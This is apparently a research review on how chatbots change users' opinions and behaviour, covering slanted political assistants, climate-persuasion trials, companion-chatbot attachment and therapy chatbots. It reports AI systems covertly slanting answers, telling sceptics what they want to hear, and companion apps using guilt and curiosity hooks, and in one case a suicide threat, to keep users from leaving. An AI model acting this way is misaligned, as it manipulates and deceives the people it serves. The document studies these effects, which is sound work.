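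Most people did not notice the assistant's slant. Of those who already agreed with the assistant, 10% said its suggestions were not balanced and reasonable, compared with 30% of those who disagreed.

A later study by Williams-Ceci and colleagues used autocomplete suggestions on more divisive issues, including the death penalty. Attitudes moved towards the assistant's side by nearly half a point on a five-point scale, according to Dolan's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (2026). Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write* reports that attitudes shifted even among people who used none of the suggested text. Even when people were warned before or after the task, "their attitudes about the issues still shifted", said Mor Naaman, who worked on both studies.

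*Reactive Writers* (2026) may help explain why a few suggested words can change a writer's views more than a sentence about UBI at the end of a budgeting answer, which the reader can ignore. A suggestion that appears mid-sentence draws the writer's attention and makes them respond to an idea they might not otherwise have considered. When they rework it in their own tone and with their own experiences, they also adopt its framing. The study was not designed to establish cause and effect, so this remains a hypothesis.

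A chatbot's slant can also affect people who are asking it for information. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2024), 299 Democrats and Republicans talked to a version of GPT-3.5 with a hidden liberal slant, a hidden conservative slant or neither. One task was about obscure topics such as covenant marriage, which is harder to dissolve than ordinary marriage. Most people began by asking the chatbot what the topic was, so its answer was often their introduction to the subject. In three of the four combinations of topic and slant, at least one party's supporters moved towards the chatbot's side compared with those who used the neutral version.

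The exception was the liberal chatbot on topics that liberals usually support. It had no detectable extra effect because the neutral chatbot had already moved both parties in a liberal direction. A chatbot's ordinary answers can therefore shift opinions even when it hasn't been instructed to persuade, and a comparison with a "neutral" model won't show that shift.

In the other task, participants played a mayor who divides money between education, welfare, public safety and services for veterans. They drew up a budget, got feedback from the chatbot and revised it. After talking to the conservative version, Democrats cut education's share by 5.7 percentage points and raised the share for veterans by 5.5 points. Republicans who talked to the liberal version raised education's share by 5.0 points and cut public safety's by 6.6 points.

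In this task, the slanted and neutral versions used much the same persuasive techniques but stressed different aspects of the budget. The conservative version, for example, talked more about safety and security. A reader who checked each statement for errors could easily miss this kind of slant.

About 54% of people with a slanted chatbot recognised its bias, but Fisher and colleagues found no sign that this protected them from being swayed. The groups were too small to rule out some protection. People who recognised the bias may also have differed from the others in ways that affected how easily they changed their minds.

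These trials used older models with a strong, deliberate slant, so they show what a slanted assistant can do, not what today's products are doing. Jakesch and colleagues and Fisher and colleagues measured opinions only in the same session. The social media test followed people for longer, and its effect faded further after the first three weeks, from 0.101 SD to between 0.06 and 0.08. After about nine weeks, it was 0.03 SD and no longer distinguishable from zero.

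The effect on one answer faded more slowly. Eight weeks after the first measurement, people who had talked to the slanted chatbot were still about 0.1 SD less likely to agree that scientists consider social media harmful to mental health. Their own view of whether social media does more good or harm had barely changed to begin with. The slower fading appeared on a single question, in a test the researchers had not registered in advance, so it could be a chance result. But most people can learn what scientists think only by being told, so a chatbot's account of expert opinion may go unchallenged for longer than its own opinions.

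## Can chatbots change what people think and do about climate change?

In several trials, a short conversation with a chatbot made people less doubtful about climate change or more willing to act on it. The effects on general attitudes were small, and in the two main trials most or all of the change faded within a month. The evidence on behaviour is weaker, because most researchers measured plans or simulated choices. None of these trials had a chatbot argue against climate science.

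### An early result with GPT-3

In *Conversational AI and equity through assessing GPT-3's communication with diverse social groups*, Chen, Shao and colleagues (2024) let people talk freely with GPT-3 about either climate change or the Black Lives Matter movement. They ran the study between December 2021 and February 2022, before ChatGPT existed, and analysed the answers of 3,290 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each person had six to twelve exchanges with the chatbot. The researchers did not tell it to persuade anyone, but its replies mostly followed the scientific consensus.

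The quarter of participants who least accepted human-caused climate change liked the chatbot less than the others did. On five-point scales, their satisfaction was 0.42 points lower and their wish to continue the chat was 0.61 points lower. People without a bachelor's degree also gave it lower ratings than graduates did. Yet on a scale from 1 to 5, the sceptics moved 0.20 points further towards accepting climate change than everyone else, and people without a degree moved 0.07 points further than graduates.

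A university news article, Barncard's *Chats with AI shift attitudes on climate change, Black Lives Matter* (2024), says the sceptics moved 6% closer to the supportive end of the scale, but the paper's figure is the difference between the sceptics' change and other people's.

Even that difference may have little to do with the chatbot. The researchers identified the sceptics from their first answers, and people who score unusually low once tend to score closer to the average the next time, because answers vary a little from one occasion to the next. If the two sets of answers had a correlation of 0.9 and a standard deviation (SD) of one point, the lowest quarter would gain about 0.17 points on everyone else without any conversation. A control group that answered twice without discussing climate change would have revealed this, but the study had none. The study is an early hint from an old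 model, and the later trials are better evidence.

### Two trials with different results

In *Addressing climate change skepticism and inaction using human-AI dialogues*, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) first asked people for their main reservation about climate change. According to the first version of the paper, the most common reservations among the 1,947 people who named one were that climate change has natural causes (15%), that the problem felt overwhelming (10%) and that climate policies would harm the economy (8%). The researchers then randomly assigned people to three groups. The first group talked with a chatbot that tried to address their reservation, and the second talked with it about an unrelated topic. The third did the same as the second, then read a message about the scientific consensus on climate change.

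The tailored conversation substantially reduced people's conviction in their own reservation, while the consensus message had no clear effect on it. Both had small effects on general climate beliefs and attitudes. The conversation had a larger effect than the message, particularly on people's willingness to make sacrifices and their donations to a climate charity. About 35% to 40% of the conversation's effect remained after a month.

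In *The promise and limitations of using GenAI to reduce climate skepticism* (2025), Hornsey and colleagues at the University of Queensland report smaller effects from two experiments in which climate sceptics had short conversations with ChatGPT. In the first, 949 people became slightly less confident in their sceptical views and slightly more willing to act. In the second, with 333 people, general scepticism and support for climate policies also changed modestly. The effects on scepticism were inconsistent between the experiments and had disappeared after two weeks, according to Remshard, Kyrychenko and colleagues in *Addressing Climate Action Misperceptions with Generative AI* (2026).

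| | Czarnek and colleagues | Hornsey and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | People with any reservation about climate change | Climate sceptics |
| Control group | Talked to a chatbot about an irrelevant topic | Read a press release about a climate science report |
| Main change | Less conviction in the person's own reservation | Less confidence in sceptical views, more willingness to act |
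| Effect at follow-up | 35% to 40% remained after a month | None detected after two weeks |

The control groups could explain part of the gap. Reading a press release about climate science may itself change minds, so Hornsey and colleagues measured what a conversation added to reading. Czarnek and colleagues' main control group received no climate information, so a larger effect was possible.

The comparison with the consensus message is a harder test for the chatbot, but the message did not suit many participants. Telling people that scientists agree about the cause of climate change does not address the concern of someone who accepts the cause and worries about heating bills. The chatbot could respond to that worry. A written message tailored to each person's reservation would have been a fairer test. In the conspiracy experiments by Costello and colleagues, a message of this kind had most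 of the effect of a full conversation.

The participants also differed. A person who feels overwhelmed by climate change already believes in it and may welcome encouragement, whereas a sceptic has to give up a belief. However, Czarnek and colleagues did not find that initial beliefs clearly changed how well the conversation worked. The conversation also substantially reduced Republicans' reservations, although less than it reduced those of Democrats and independents.

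The choice of what to measure probably matters more. Someone can drop one objection, such as that volcanoes emit more carbon dioxide than people do, and remain almost as sceptical overall because they have others. Czarnek and colleagues found a substantial effect on the specific objection but only small effects on general attitudes. The two trials therefore largely agree about general attitudes.

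The findings on persistence from Hornsey and colleagues and from Czarnek and colleagues may also be more consistent than they seem. If an effect starts at 0.25 SD and 36% of it survives, 0.09 SD remains. Reliably detecting even 0.1 SD takes about 1,600 people in each of two groups. Hornsey's two experiments had fewer than 1,300 people combined, so they could easily have missed an effect that faded at the rate Czarnek and colleagues found.

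Hornsey and colleagues also found that six-round conversations worked no better than three-round ones. This fits the evidence that a chatbot's first few arguments produce most of its effect, but it does not show what happens when someone returns a week later with a new question. Talk2AI included climate change among its topics but lacked the control group needed to measure this.

Facts seem to have mattered here too. Czarnek and colleagues' chatbot mostly presented facts, along with encouragement and examples that made climate change feel closer. It rarely appealed to people's values or quoted sources from their own political group, and when it did, beliefs changed less. This is a correlation, and the chatbot may have turned to such appeals when a conversation was already going badly.

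Language models can also be used to influence people's views on climate change without a conversation. *Climate Change Communication in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Schäfer, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a review, describes an experiment by Bence Bago and colleagues in which a model rewrote the headlines of climate articles in a simulated social media feed. Sceptics engaged more with the new headlines and moved modestly towards the scientific consensus. A headline takes seconds to read and reaches people who would never start a conversation about the climate, so rewritten headlines could have more influence across a population than chatbot conversations, even if they persuade each reader less. The review also notes that researchers rarely compare chatbots with similar messages written by people.

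### Plans, pledges and purchases

People who are already worried about the climate often don't know which actions make a difference. Remshard and colleagues recruited 1,201 Americans from the most concerned group in a standard survey and assigned them to one of four conditions:

- The first group talked with GPT-4.1, which had a list of climate actions and their effects and used each person's circumstances to suggest feasible ones. It would not recommend a heat pump to someone who rented their home, for example.
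- The second group talked with GPT-4.1 without this information.
- The third group searched Google, with its AI summaries removed, and had to open at least five links.
- The fourth group did none of these things.

Participants then ranked 14 actions by how much they reduce a person's emissions and said how likely they were to take them.

| Group | Average error in ranking (places) | Intention to take high-impact actions (1 to 5) |
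|---|---|---|
| Climate chatbot | 4.01 | 3.56 |
| Ordinary chatbot | 4.23 | 3.43 |
| Web search | 4.18 | 3.36 |
| No intervention | 4.26 | 3.40 |

The climate chatbot raised intentions by 0.22 SD more than web search did, but did not clearly improve knowledge more. Intentions were 0.18 SD higher with the chatbot than with no intervention, but this difference fell just short of statistical significance after a correction for multiple comparisons. Support for climate policies did not change, probably because it already averaged about 85 out of 100.

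Participants did not learn very much. Even those who had used the climate chatbot ranked the 14 actions only somewhat better than random guessing, which would give an average error of about 4.6 places. On a simpler test, in which participants rated each action's effect as small, moderate or large, the groups did not differ.

Remshard and colleagues conclude that web search improved knowledge but not intentions, while the ordinary chatbot raised intentions but not knowledge. The averages give little support for this, since people who searched ranked the actions only 0.08 places more accurately than those who did nothing, and users of the ordinary chatbot scored only 0.03 points higher on intentions. The evidence supports a modest benefit from the specialised chatbot and little from web search or the ordinary chatbot.

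Better knowledge does not seem to explain the stronger intentions, since the researchers found no sign that the chatbot raised intentions by improving people's rankings. It may have helped by suggesting things that a particular person could do, but whether people did them is unknown. If intentions carried over into behaviour as they did in the experiments that Webb and Sheeran pooled, a gain of 0.18 SD in intentions would lead to a gain of about 0.1 SD in behaviour.

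*AI persuading AI vs AI persuading Humans* (Doudkin, Pataranutaporn and Maes, 2025) reports a trial with a similar aim. About 1,200 Americans either read a fixed statement about the climate and plastic use or talked with a chatbot, which in some cases adapted to the person. Their answers about environmental behaviour barely changed. Remshard and colleagues cite the trial as a case where a personalised chatbot backfired, leaving people with weaker intentions than a fixed message did.

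Doudkin and colleagues ran the same test on language models simulating participants, and the simulated participants changed their answers markedly. A campaign that tested its chatbot on a simulated audience would therefore have greatly overestimated the chatbot's effect.

Giving the chatbot a face and a voice may help with some choices. In Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn's *Whale You Go Green?* (2026), 576 Americans either talked with a text chatbot or one of four animated characters for at least five minutes, or had no conversation. The characters were a beluga whale, an unnamed woman and imitations of the activist Greta Thunberg and the actor Emma Watson. Before and after, participants chose between two equally priced versions of each of four household products, one with less packaging. Nobody bought or received anything.

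Each of the four voiced characters increased the number of low-packaging choices, by 0.40 to 0.61 out of four compared with no conversation. The text chatbot had no effect, even though it had the same facts about packaging as the characters. Because the characters combined an image, a voice and spoken conversation, the trial cannot show which of these caused the increase.

Repeating the task also had a large effect. People who had no conversation made 0.57 more low-packaging choices the second time, more than half the rise in each of the voiced groups. They had answered questions about the environment in between, and some probably guessed what the researchers hoped for. Talking to a friendly character could strengthen the wish to give the answer the researchers wanted, so the extra choices may overstate what people would do in a shop.

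Only the beluga improved general environmental attitudes compared with no conversation. None of the characters clearly changed people's support for climate policies, their denial of climate change, their willingness to share climate information or how much of a bonus payment they pledged to a climate cause. Czarnek and colleagues' chatbot did increase donations, perhaps because it addressed each person's reasons for holding back, while these conversations were mostly about packaging.

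About two months later, 287 people returned, half of the original group. Those who had met the beluga still made 0.66 more low-packaging choices than those who had no conversation. The estimates for the other characters were smaller and could have been due to chance, but the beluga did not clearly outperform them. One participant who had met the beluga wrote, "I didn't think it would stick with me but it did," and described now looking for ways to refill or reuse products.

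This is weak evidence that the effect of a single conversation lasts, because participants could have another session with the same character between the two main ones. Due to a technical fault, usable records of that extra session exist for only 142 people. Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn therefore treat the later result as the effect of the whole series of sessions.

### Can a chatbot increase doubt?

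A chatbot could probably make people more sceptical about climate change, but there is little direct evidence. The closest experiments tested chatbots that promote conspiracy theories, and are discussed with the measures for reducing risk. Chatbots have also persuaded people in both directions on political questions. A chatbot arguing that climate change is natural would have little sound evidence to use, but in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, false claims seemed to persuade people about as well as true ones.

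A chatbot could discourage climate action using only true claims. Many of the reservations that Czarnek and colleagues recorded were about costs or helplessness. The chatbot could strengthen them by accurately stating the price of a heat pump or one household's tiny share of global emissions, while leaving out subsidies and the effect of many households acting together.

There is more evidence about what chatbots say about climate change than about how their answers affect people. According to NCSE's *What We’re Up Against*, Grok 3 gave "both sides" answers when asked whether climate change was an urgent threat, whereas earlier versions of Grok and its main competitors followed the scientific consensus. Climate scientist Andrew Dessler, who compared the chatbots, suspected that xAI had programmed the change deliberately. In Scientific American's *Elon Musk’s Grok Chatbot Has Started Reciting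 Climate Denial Talking Points*, Grok's answers varied when reporters repeated the question. One answer presented the claims that everyone will die and that climate change is a hoax as two extremes, while another included a caveat that many scientists would accept.

In 2025 the campaign group Global Witness tested whether chatbots adjust their climate answers to the user. It presented ChatGPT, Grok and Meta AI with two invented people, one who trusted scientists and mainstream news and one who distrusted scientists and doubted that COVID-19 was real. Neither said anything about the climate, according to a copy of the report in the AI Incident Database. All three chatbots gave the first person reasonably reliable information. Meta AI gave the second person much the same answers, but ChatGPT's answers changed considerably and Grok's changed most, The Nerve reported. Grok called attendees of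 the COP30 climate talks "globalist parasites", according to Common Dreams' *AI chatbots share climate conspiracies, denial and disinformation* (2025).

The test suggests that when a user shows one kind of distrust, a chatbot can infer that they would welcome another. The test used only two invented users, so it cannot show how often this happens in real conversations.

In *Confirming Our Biases?*, Adas, Tsvilodub and colleagues (2026) measured the tendency more systematically, on ten topics including climate change. They told six language models that the user believed, or did not believe, that human activity is the main cause of climate change, and asked for a yes or no answer. In some prompts, the user also asked for evidence that supported or challenged their view. On climate change, 63% of the answers to these prompts matched the request. If the request had no effect, 50% would match,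 because every prompt asking for support had a counterpart asking for a challenge. The request therefore determined the answer about a quarter of the time, the lowest rate of the ten topics.

When users stated their belief without asking for support or a challenge, 54% of the answers agreed with them, so stating the belief changed roughly one answer in twelve. Even this effect is uncertain, because the result was barely statistically significant and the researchers counted ten repetitions of each prompt as independent answers. So a sceptic who asks a neutral question will usually get the same answer as anyone else, but is more likely to be told they are right if they ask for supporting evidence.

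The sceptics who talked to GPT-3 were less keen to keep talking to it or recommend it. Chen, Shao and colleagues suggested that companies might align chatbots with users' opinions to avoid losing users.

A trial could test the effect on users by randomly assigning sceptics to an agreeable chatbot or an accurate one for several weeks.

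## What do weeks with a companion chatbot do to attachment and preferences?

People use companion chatbots for friendship, romance or emotional company. In a trial with 2,028 people, some used a warm, sociable chatbot for four weeks and others used a cold one. Compared with the cold chatbot, the warm one made people sadder to part with it and more interested in AI companionship, although its appeal faded. The warm chatbot did not improve people's mental health or social lives. In another month-long trial, people who talked with ChatGPT about personal matters became more likely to choose an AI for such conversations. Researchers do not yet know whether attachment also makes people easier to persuade.

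### How a bond could lead to influence

In the usual account, attachment starts when someone tells a chatbot about their life, gets attentive replies and feels understood. They begin to bring it their problems and act on its advice, and they miss it when it is unavailable. Someone who always asks the chatbot first about a job offer or a quarrel may hear fewer other opinions and find it hard to leave the chatbot even if its advice is bad.

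*How AI Companionship Develops* (Hwang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 303 users of companion chatbots. Those who saw their companion as able to think and act, felt socially connected to it and engaged with it more also tended to report a stronger psychological impact, such as attachment, though these findings are correlational. Then 110 of them talked to a plain research chatbot once a week for four weeks. From the third week, they began to see it much as they saw their own companion. Part of the bond may therefore come from users' expectations and behaviour rather than from any one product.

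Randomised trials have tested how a chatbot's behaviour affects disclosure, perceived understanding, reliance and distress at separation, but they have not shown that each of these causes the next. The evidence is weakest for the link from attachment to persuasion. In the conspiracy experiments, people who trusted AI more were easier to persuade, but trust is not the same as attachment, and it was not randomly assigned.

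### A dial for warmth

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when a chatbot seeks a relationship with its user. Such a chatbot uses humour, claims to have feelings and experiences, talks about itself and appears invested in the user.

They controlled this behaviour with a steering vector. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and each layer represents the text as long lists of numbers. A steering vector is another list of the same length, which the software adds to those numbers at one layer:

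new numbers = old numbers + *λv*

Here *v* is the vector and *λ* sets its strength. A positive *λ* makes the chatbot warmer, a negative one makes it colder and more formal, and zero leaves it unchanged.

To find the vector *v*, the researchers used about 16,000 pairs of replies, each with one reply that sought a relationship and one that avoided one. They adjusted *v* until adding it made the first kind of reply more likely and subtracting it made the second kind more likely. They applied it to the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1.

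A system prompt would have been simpler than steering the model, but users can persuade a prompted chatbot to drop its role. When simulated users asked for a different style, prompted chatbots shifted by about 4 points on a ten-point scale, while the steered model shifted by less than 0.25.

As a side effect, the vector raised the model's score on a sycophancy test from 37% at *λ* = −1.5 to 89% at *λ* = 1.5. The trial used a narrower range, from −1 to 1, but the warmer versions probably still agreed with people more. Some of the effects below may therefore come from agreement rather than warmth.

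In the main trial, a representative sample of UK adults talked to the chatbot for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks in spring 2025. Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned each person to one of five strengths, to emotional or political topics, and to a chatbot with or without memory of earlier conversations. Of the 1,996 people who had at least one conversation, 91% finished.

Another 1,506 people had a single session and answered more questions about a month later. The researchers did not randomly assign people to one study or the other, so comparisons between the studies are weaker evidence than comparisons between versions of the chatbot.

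### Less appeal, more attachment

The table compares the two warm versions with the two cold ones. All scales run from 0 to 100. The last row shows results from the end of the trial, and the others are averages over the month.

| Outcome | Advantage of the warm versions (points) |
|---|---|
| Engaging | 7.4 |
| Likeable | 5.4 |
| Helpful | 0.2, within the range of chance |
| Feeling connected and understood | 10.3 |
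| Sadness when the week's conversations end | 6.0 |
| Reliance on the chatbot | 2.7 |
| Comfort with sharing personal thoughts | 2.5 |
| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future | 5.8 |

In the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones, but by the twentieth the gap had shrunk to 4 points. About half of this narrowing came from people tiring of the warm versions, and the rest came from people growing to like the cold ones.

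People's sadness at parting from the chatbot grew by 1.9 points a week on average, and slightly faster with warmer versions. But their feeling of being understood by it fell by 1.7 points a week, and also fell faster with warmer versions.

Each Friday, participants rated how sad they were that their conversations were finished for the week. Most of the rise in sadness came in the final week, when the conversations ended for good, so it may reflect the end of the trial more than a bond that grew steadily from week to week.

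Kirk and colleagues also measured attachment through behaviour. At the end, participants could leave at once or spend extra unpaid time saying goodbye to the chatbot. About 44% said goodbye, and the odds of doing so were about twice as high as after a single session. Goodbye rates did not clearly differ on average between the warm and cold versions, partly because many people also said goodbye to the coldest one. About 16% of those people felt more negative about it afterwards, compared with 2% to 3.5% for the other versions.

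Appeal, attachment and interest in future companionship all peaked when the chatbot's warmth was set to a moderate strength of 0.5, and were lower at full strength. The researchers then scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that newer ones sought relationships more. The median model from 2025 corresponded to a strength of 0.28, so a further increase would have brought it closer to the peak.

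Over the month, about 23% of participants became sadder at parting from the chatbot while liking it less, a combination that Kirk and colleagues regard as a sign of dependency. They estimate that warm versions produced one extra case for every 23 people compared with cold versions, and that warm, emotional conversations produced one for every 11 compared with cold, political ones. The method counts anyone who changed in both of these ways, however slightly, so the figures do not show how many people had a clinical problem.

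Memory made little difference to most outcomes, although people clearly noticed it. The five-day personalisation trial found much the same for closeness.

### Well-being and beliefs about AI

People felt slightly better right after talking to a warm version than after talking to a cold one, by 2.5 points, but this benefit shrank over the month. It did not carry over into lasting well-being. Scores on questionnaires about depression, anxiety and general well-being differed by 0.00 SD between the warm and cold versions, with a plausible range of 0.05 SD either way. For loneliness and social connection, the difference was 0.04 SD and could have been due to chance.

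These estimates are precise enough to rule out all but very small average effects of warmth. Because both groups used a chatbot, they do not show whether using one is better or worse than not using one.

People who discussed their emotions with a chatbot for a month ended up in slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 SD. Compared with people who had only one session, the politics group was somewhat better off and the emotions group about the same. Kirk and colleagues therefore suspect that discussing emotions failed to bring a benefit rather than directly causing harm, though this relies on comparing results across two studies.

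Using the warm versions for four weeks also raised people's ratings of how conscious AI assistants seem by 11 points. It moved people 4.9 points towards believing that AI is conscious and has feelings, although most still did not believe it. A single session had no clear effect on this belief a month later.

The trial shows that weeks of use can change an opinion even when the conversations are officially about something else. But a chatbot that claims to have feelings gives its user false evidence that bears directly on that opinion, so the result may not extend to beliefs about other subjects. Kirk and colleagues also had participants discuss moral dilemmas and charitable donations with the chatbot every week. Those results could show whether a warm chatbot is more persuasive, but the team has reserved them for a separate paper.

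### Choosing an AI again

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), researchers from MIT and OpenAI, ran a similar trial with ChatGPT, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*. They analysed 981 people whom they had asked to use the chatbot for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their own choice.

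Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, used the same trial to study preferences. At the start and end, participants said whether they would choose an AI to talk to about personal issues, and whether they would choose a human. They could choose both.

| Assigned topics | Would choose an AI, before and after | Would choose a human, before and after |
|---|---|---|
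| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Own choice | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Impersonal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |

Everyone used ChatGPT, so the difference between the groups must come from what they talked about. The personal group was keener on AI from the start, but the result held after the researchers adjusted for that. The change among people who picked their own topics is the most relevant to ordinary use, because nobody had told them to discuss their private lives.

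Preference for AI also rose more among people whose chatbot had more often validated their feelings or expressed affection. This correlation doesn't show that the chatbot's replies caused the rise, since people who share more problems also get more sympathy.

Shi and colleagues also ran two experiments, each with a single five-minute conversation. Participants recalled an emotional experience and said whether they would rather share it with an AI or with another participant. The researchers then randomly assigned them to one or the other. Afterwards, 70% of those who had talked to an AI said they would choose an AI next time, compared with 46% of those who had talked to a human.

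Most of this effect came from talking to a human rather than to an AI. Of the people assigned to an AI, 68% had wanted one beforehand, and their preference barely changed overall. Of those assigned to a human, 62% had wanted an AI, and that share fell by 16 or 17 percentage points. These people found their human partner much less judgemental than they had expected. The month-long trial is therefore better evidence that talking to an AI itself increases the preference for AI.

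People rated the AI's support above the human's only if they had wanted an AI. Another model rated the AI's replies as equally empathetic whether or not the person had wanted an AI, so the difference probably came from how people received the replies.

The experiments compared the AI with a stranger, and a close friend might have fared better. The experiments and the month-long trial also relied on what people said they would do, and did not track whom they turned to later.

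### Do companions make people less lonely?

There is good evidence that a conversation with a companion chatbot relieves loneliness for a while. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), Julian De Freitas and colleagues found that it did so about as well as a conversation with another person, and better than watching YouTube videos. Loneliness also fell in a study where people talked to a companion for 15 minutes a day for a week. Feeling heard seemed to explain much of the benefit.

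Some users report much larger benefits. A 2024 survey by Bethanie Maples and colleagues covered 1,006 students who used the companion app Replika, and 3% of them said it had halted their suicidal thoughts. The survey had no comparison group, but even a rare benefit of this kind would matter.

It is less clear whether the relief builds up over a month. Loneliness fell slightly in the ChatGPT trial, but participants also spent less time with other people. Fang and colleagues point out that the trial had no group without a chatbot, so holidays or the time of year could explain both changes.

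People who used ChatGPT for longer each day ended the month lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it, and they socialised less, even after the researchers controlled for their starting levels. This does not show that longer use caused these outcomes, because participants chose how long to talk beyond the required five minutes a day.

The final analysis included fewer than four in ten of the 2,539 people who enrolled, and those who dropped out or skipped sessions may have differed from the rest. Most participants had never used a companion chatbot before the study, and on average they talked to it for only about five minutes a day.

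The two month-long trials compared personal conversations with different alternatives and measured different outcomes. Kirk and colleagues found that personal conversations increased reliance on the chatbot compared with political debates, and they counted acting on its advice as reliance. In the ChatGPT trial, Fang and colleagues asked participants about distress and a need for the chatbot, and found that personal conversations were associated with slightly less emotional dependence than conversations on any topic. Someone can act on a chatbot's advice without being upset when it is unavailable, so both results could be right even though they seem to conflict.

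The short-term studies are also compatible with the trial by Kirk and colleagues, because a conversation can ease loneliness for an evening without changing how many friends someone has. Neither month-long trial selected participants for loneliness, though lonely people have the most to gain from a companion chatbot and may also be at the greatest risk of harm.

### Keeping users from leaving

Companion apps earn money from subscriptions, purchases and advertisements, so the companies that make them have a reason to keep people talking. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) tested what six popular apps do when a user says goodbye. The researchers had a language model play the user, exchange four messages with the companion and then send a goodbye message. They repeated this 200 times per app.

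In five of the apps, 37% of replies used an emotional tactic to delay the user, such as appealing to guilt, hinting at something the user would miss, or describing an attempt to hold them back. The rate ranged from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz, and was 26.5% for Character.AI. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on well-being, never used these tactics. The tactics appeared after only a few messages, so they did not depend on a long relationship.

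The researchers then tested the tactics on 1,161 people who had talked to a chatbot for 15 minutes. When the chatbot simply said goodbye, people sent another 0.23 messages on average and stayed for 16 seconds. When it replied, "But before you go, I want to say one more thing", they sent 3.6 messages and stayed for 98 seconds. The paper's headline claim of up to 14 times more engagement therefore refers to messages, while time spent rose only about sixfold.

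A needier reply, which began "I exist solely for you, remember?", kept people for 42 seconds. A hint that the chatbot had more to say made people curious, other tactics made some angry enough to answer back, and many people were being polite. They did not stay because they were enjoying themselves. In a sample of people who kept writing, three-quarters repeated that they wanted to leave.

In another experiment, the hint worked as well after 15 minutes of conversation as after 5. Nobody tested it on people who had used a companion chatbot for months, or measured whether an extra minute per conversation leads to a habit over time.

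Needy and controlling replies put the company at risk of losing users. Among 1,137 other people who read the replies, those who saw the needy one were much more inclined to stop using such an app than those who saw a neutral goodbye. The hint had no such effect, so the tactic that held people longest also carried little risk of annoying them.

Real relationships with companions can involve stronger pressure. For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 young adults who had been in a romantic relationship with an AI, most of whom also shared parts of their chats. Some companions begged for love or made unwanted sexual advances, and one threatened suicide when the user suggested breaking up. The researchers recruited partly from people who had posted about their experiences online, so the study shows that such behaviour occurs but not how often.

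### The sale of Character.AI

A bond with a companion also depends on the company that runs it. De Freitas and colleagues note that some users reacted with something like grief when Replika removed erotic roleplay. The company also holds everything users have confided. Participants in the trial by Kirk and colleagues rated their comfort with sharing personal thoughts at 68 out of 100 on average.

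Character.AI, which lets people talk to characters created by other users, filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 and put its app and user data up for sale. Earlier that year, it settled several lawsuits accusing it of pushing teenagers towards self-harm and suicide. Dupré (2026) reports in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* that, according to state attorneys general, the data include chats from more than 21 million American accounts, 2.1 million of them belonging to minors. Hong (2026) reports in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* that the first bid was $10 million and put no privacy limits on the buyer.

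Forty-two attorneys general opposed Character.AI's bankruptcy sale, saying the company had promised never to sell users' data (Constantin, 2026, *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say*). The company argued that its privacy policy allowed the transfer (*Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats*, 2026). Users may have relied instead on what the characters told them. In a test by two consumer groups, a character posing as a therapist promised, "Anything you share here stays just between you and me" (Jones, 2026, *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*).

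Dupré reports that the judge approved the $10 million bid as the starting point for an auction scheduled for 1 December, on condition that the company reveal who was behind the bid. Selling the app with its data could let users keep their characters, but it could also give a new owner control of how the characters behave and of the record of what users have told them.

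## How does a chatbot used for therapy or personal advice change its users?

In trials lasting a few weeks, therapy chatbots have modestly reduced depression, but their advantage mostly disappears when the comparison group also has a chatbot to talk to. Most people say they follow a general-purpose chatbot's personal advice, but it does not seem to improve their well-being. Chatbots that agree too readily can make people more certain that they are right in a quarrel and, over three weeks, slightly less satisfied with their human contacts.

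### Trials of therapy chatbots

The first randomised trial of a therapy chatbot, in 2017, tested Woebot, which was built before today's language models. Woebot taught techniques from cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), which helps people notice and change unhelpful thoughts and habits. The review *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots* reports that students who used it for two weeks became about 0.44 standard deviations (SD) less depressed than students who received only information, but not clearly less anxious.

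The best-known trial of a chatbot built on a language model is Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau and colleagues' *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment* (2025). Its 210 participants had depression, generalised anxiety disorder or a high risk of an eating disorder. For four weeks, 106 used Therabot, a chatbot developed at Dartmouth College from CBT dialogues, while the other 104 were on a waiting list. Therabot's users could then continue for another four weeks without daily reminders. They sent an average of 260 messages, and their bond with the chatbot was about as strong as outpatients' bond with a human therapist.

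Depressive symptoms fell by an average of 51% among Therabot's users, anxiety by 31% and concerns related to eating disorders by 19%, according to Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026). These percentages overstate the chatbot's effect because people on the waiting list also improved. On a depression questionnaire scored from 0 to 27, Therabot's users improved by 7.9 points over eight weeks and people on the waiting list by 4.2, so about half of the users' improvement might have happened without it.

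A waiting list is also an easy comparison to beat, as *Blocking the Reflection* points out. People on it know they are not getting treatment and may put off seeking other help. Staff also supervised the trial closely. They stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, such as suicidal thoughts, and corrected 13 inappropriate replies, so the results may not apply to a chatbot that nobody monitors.

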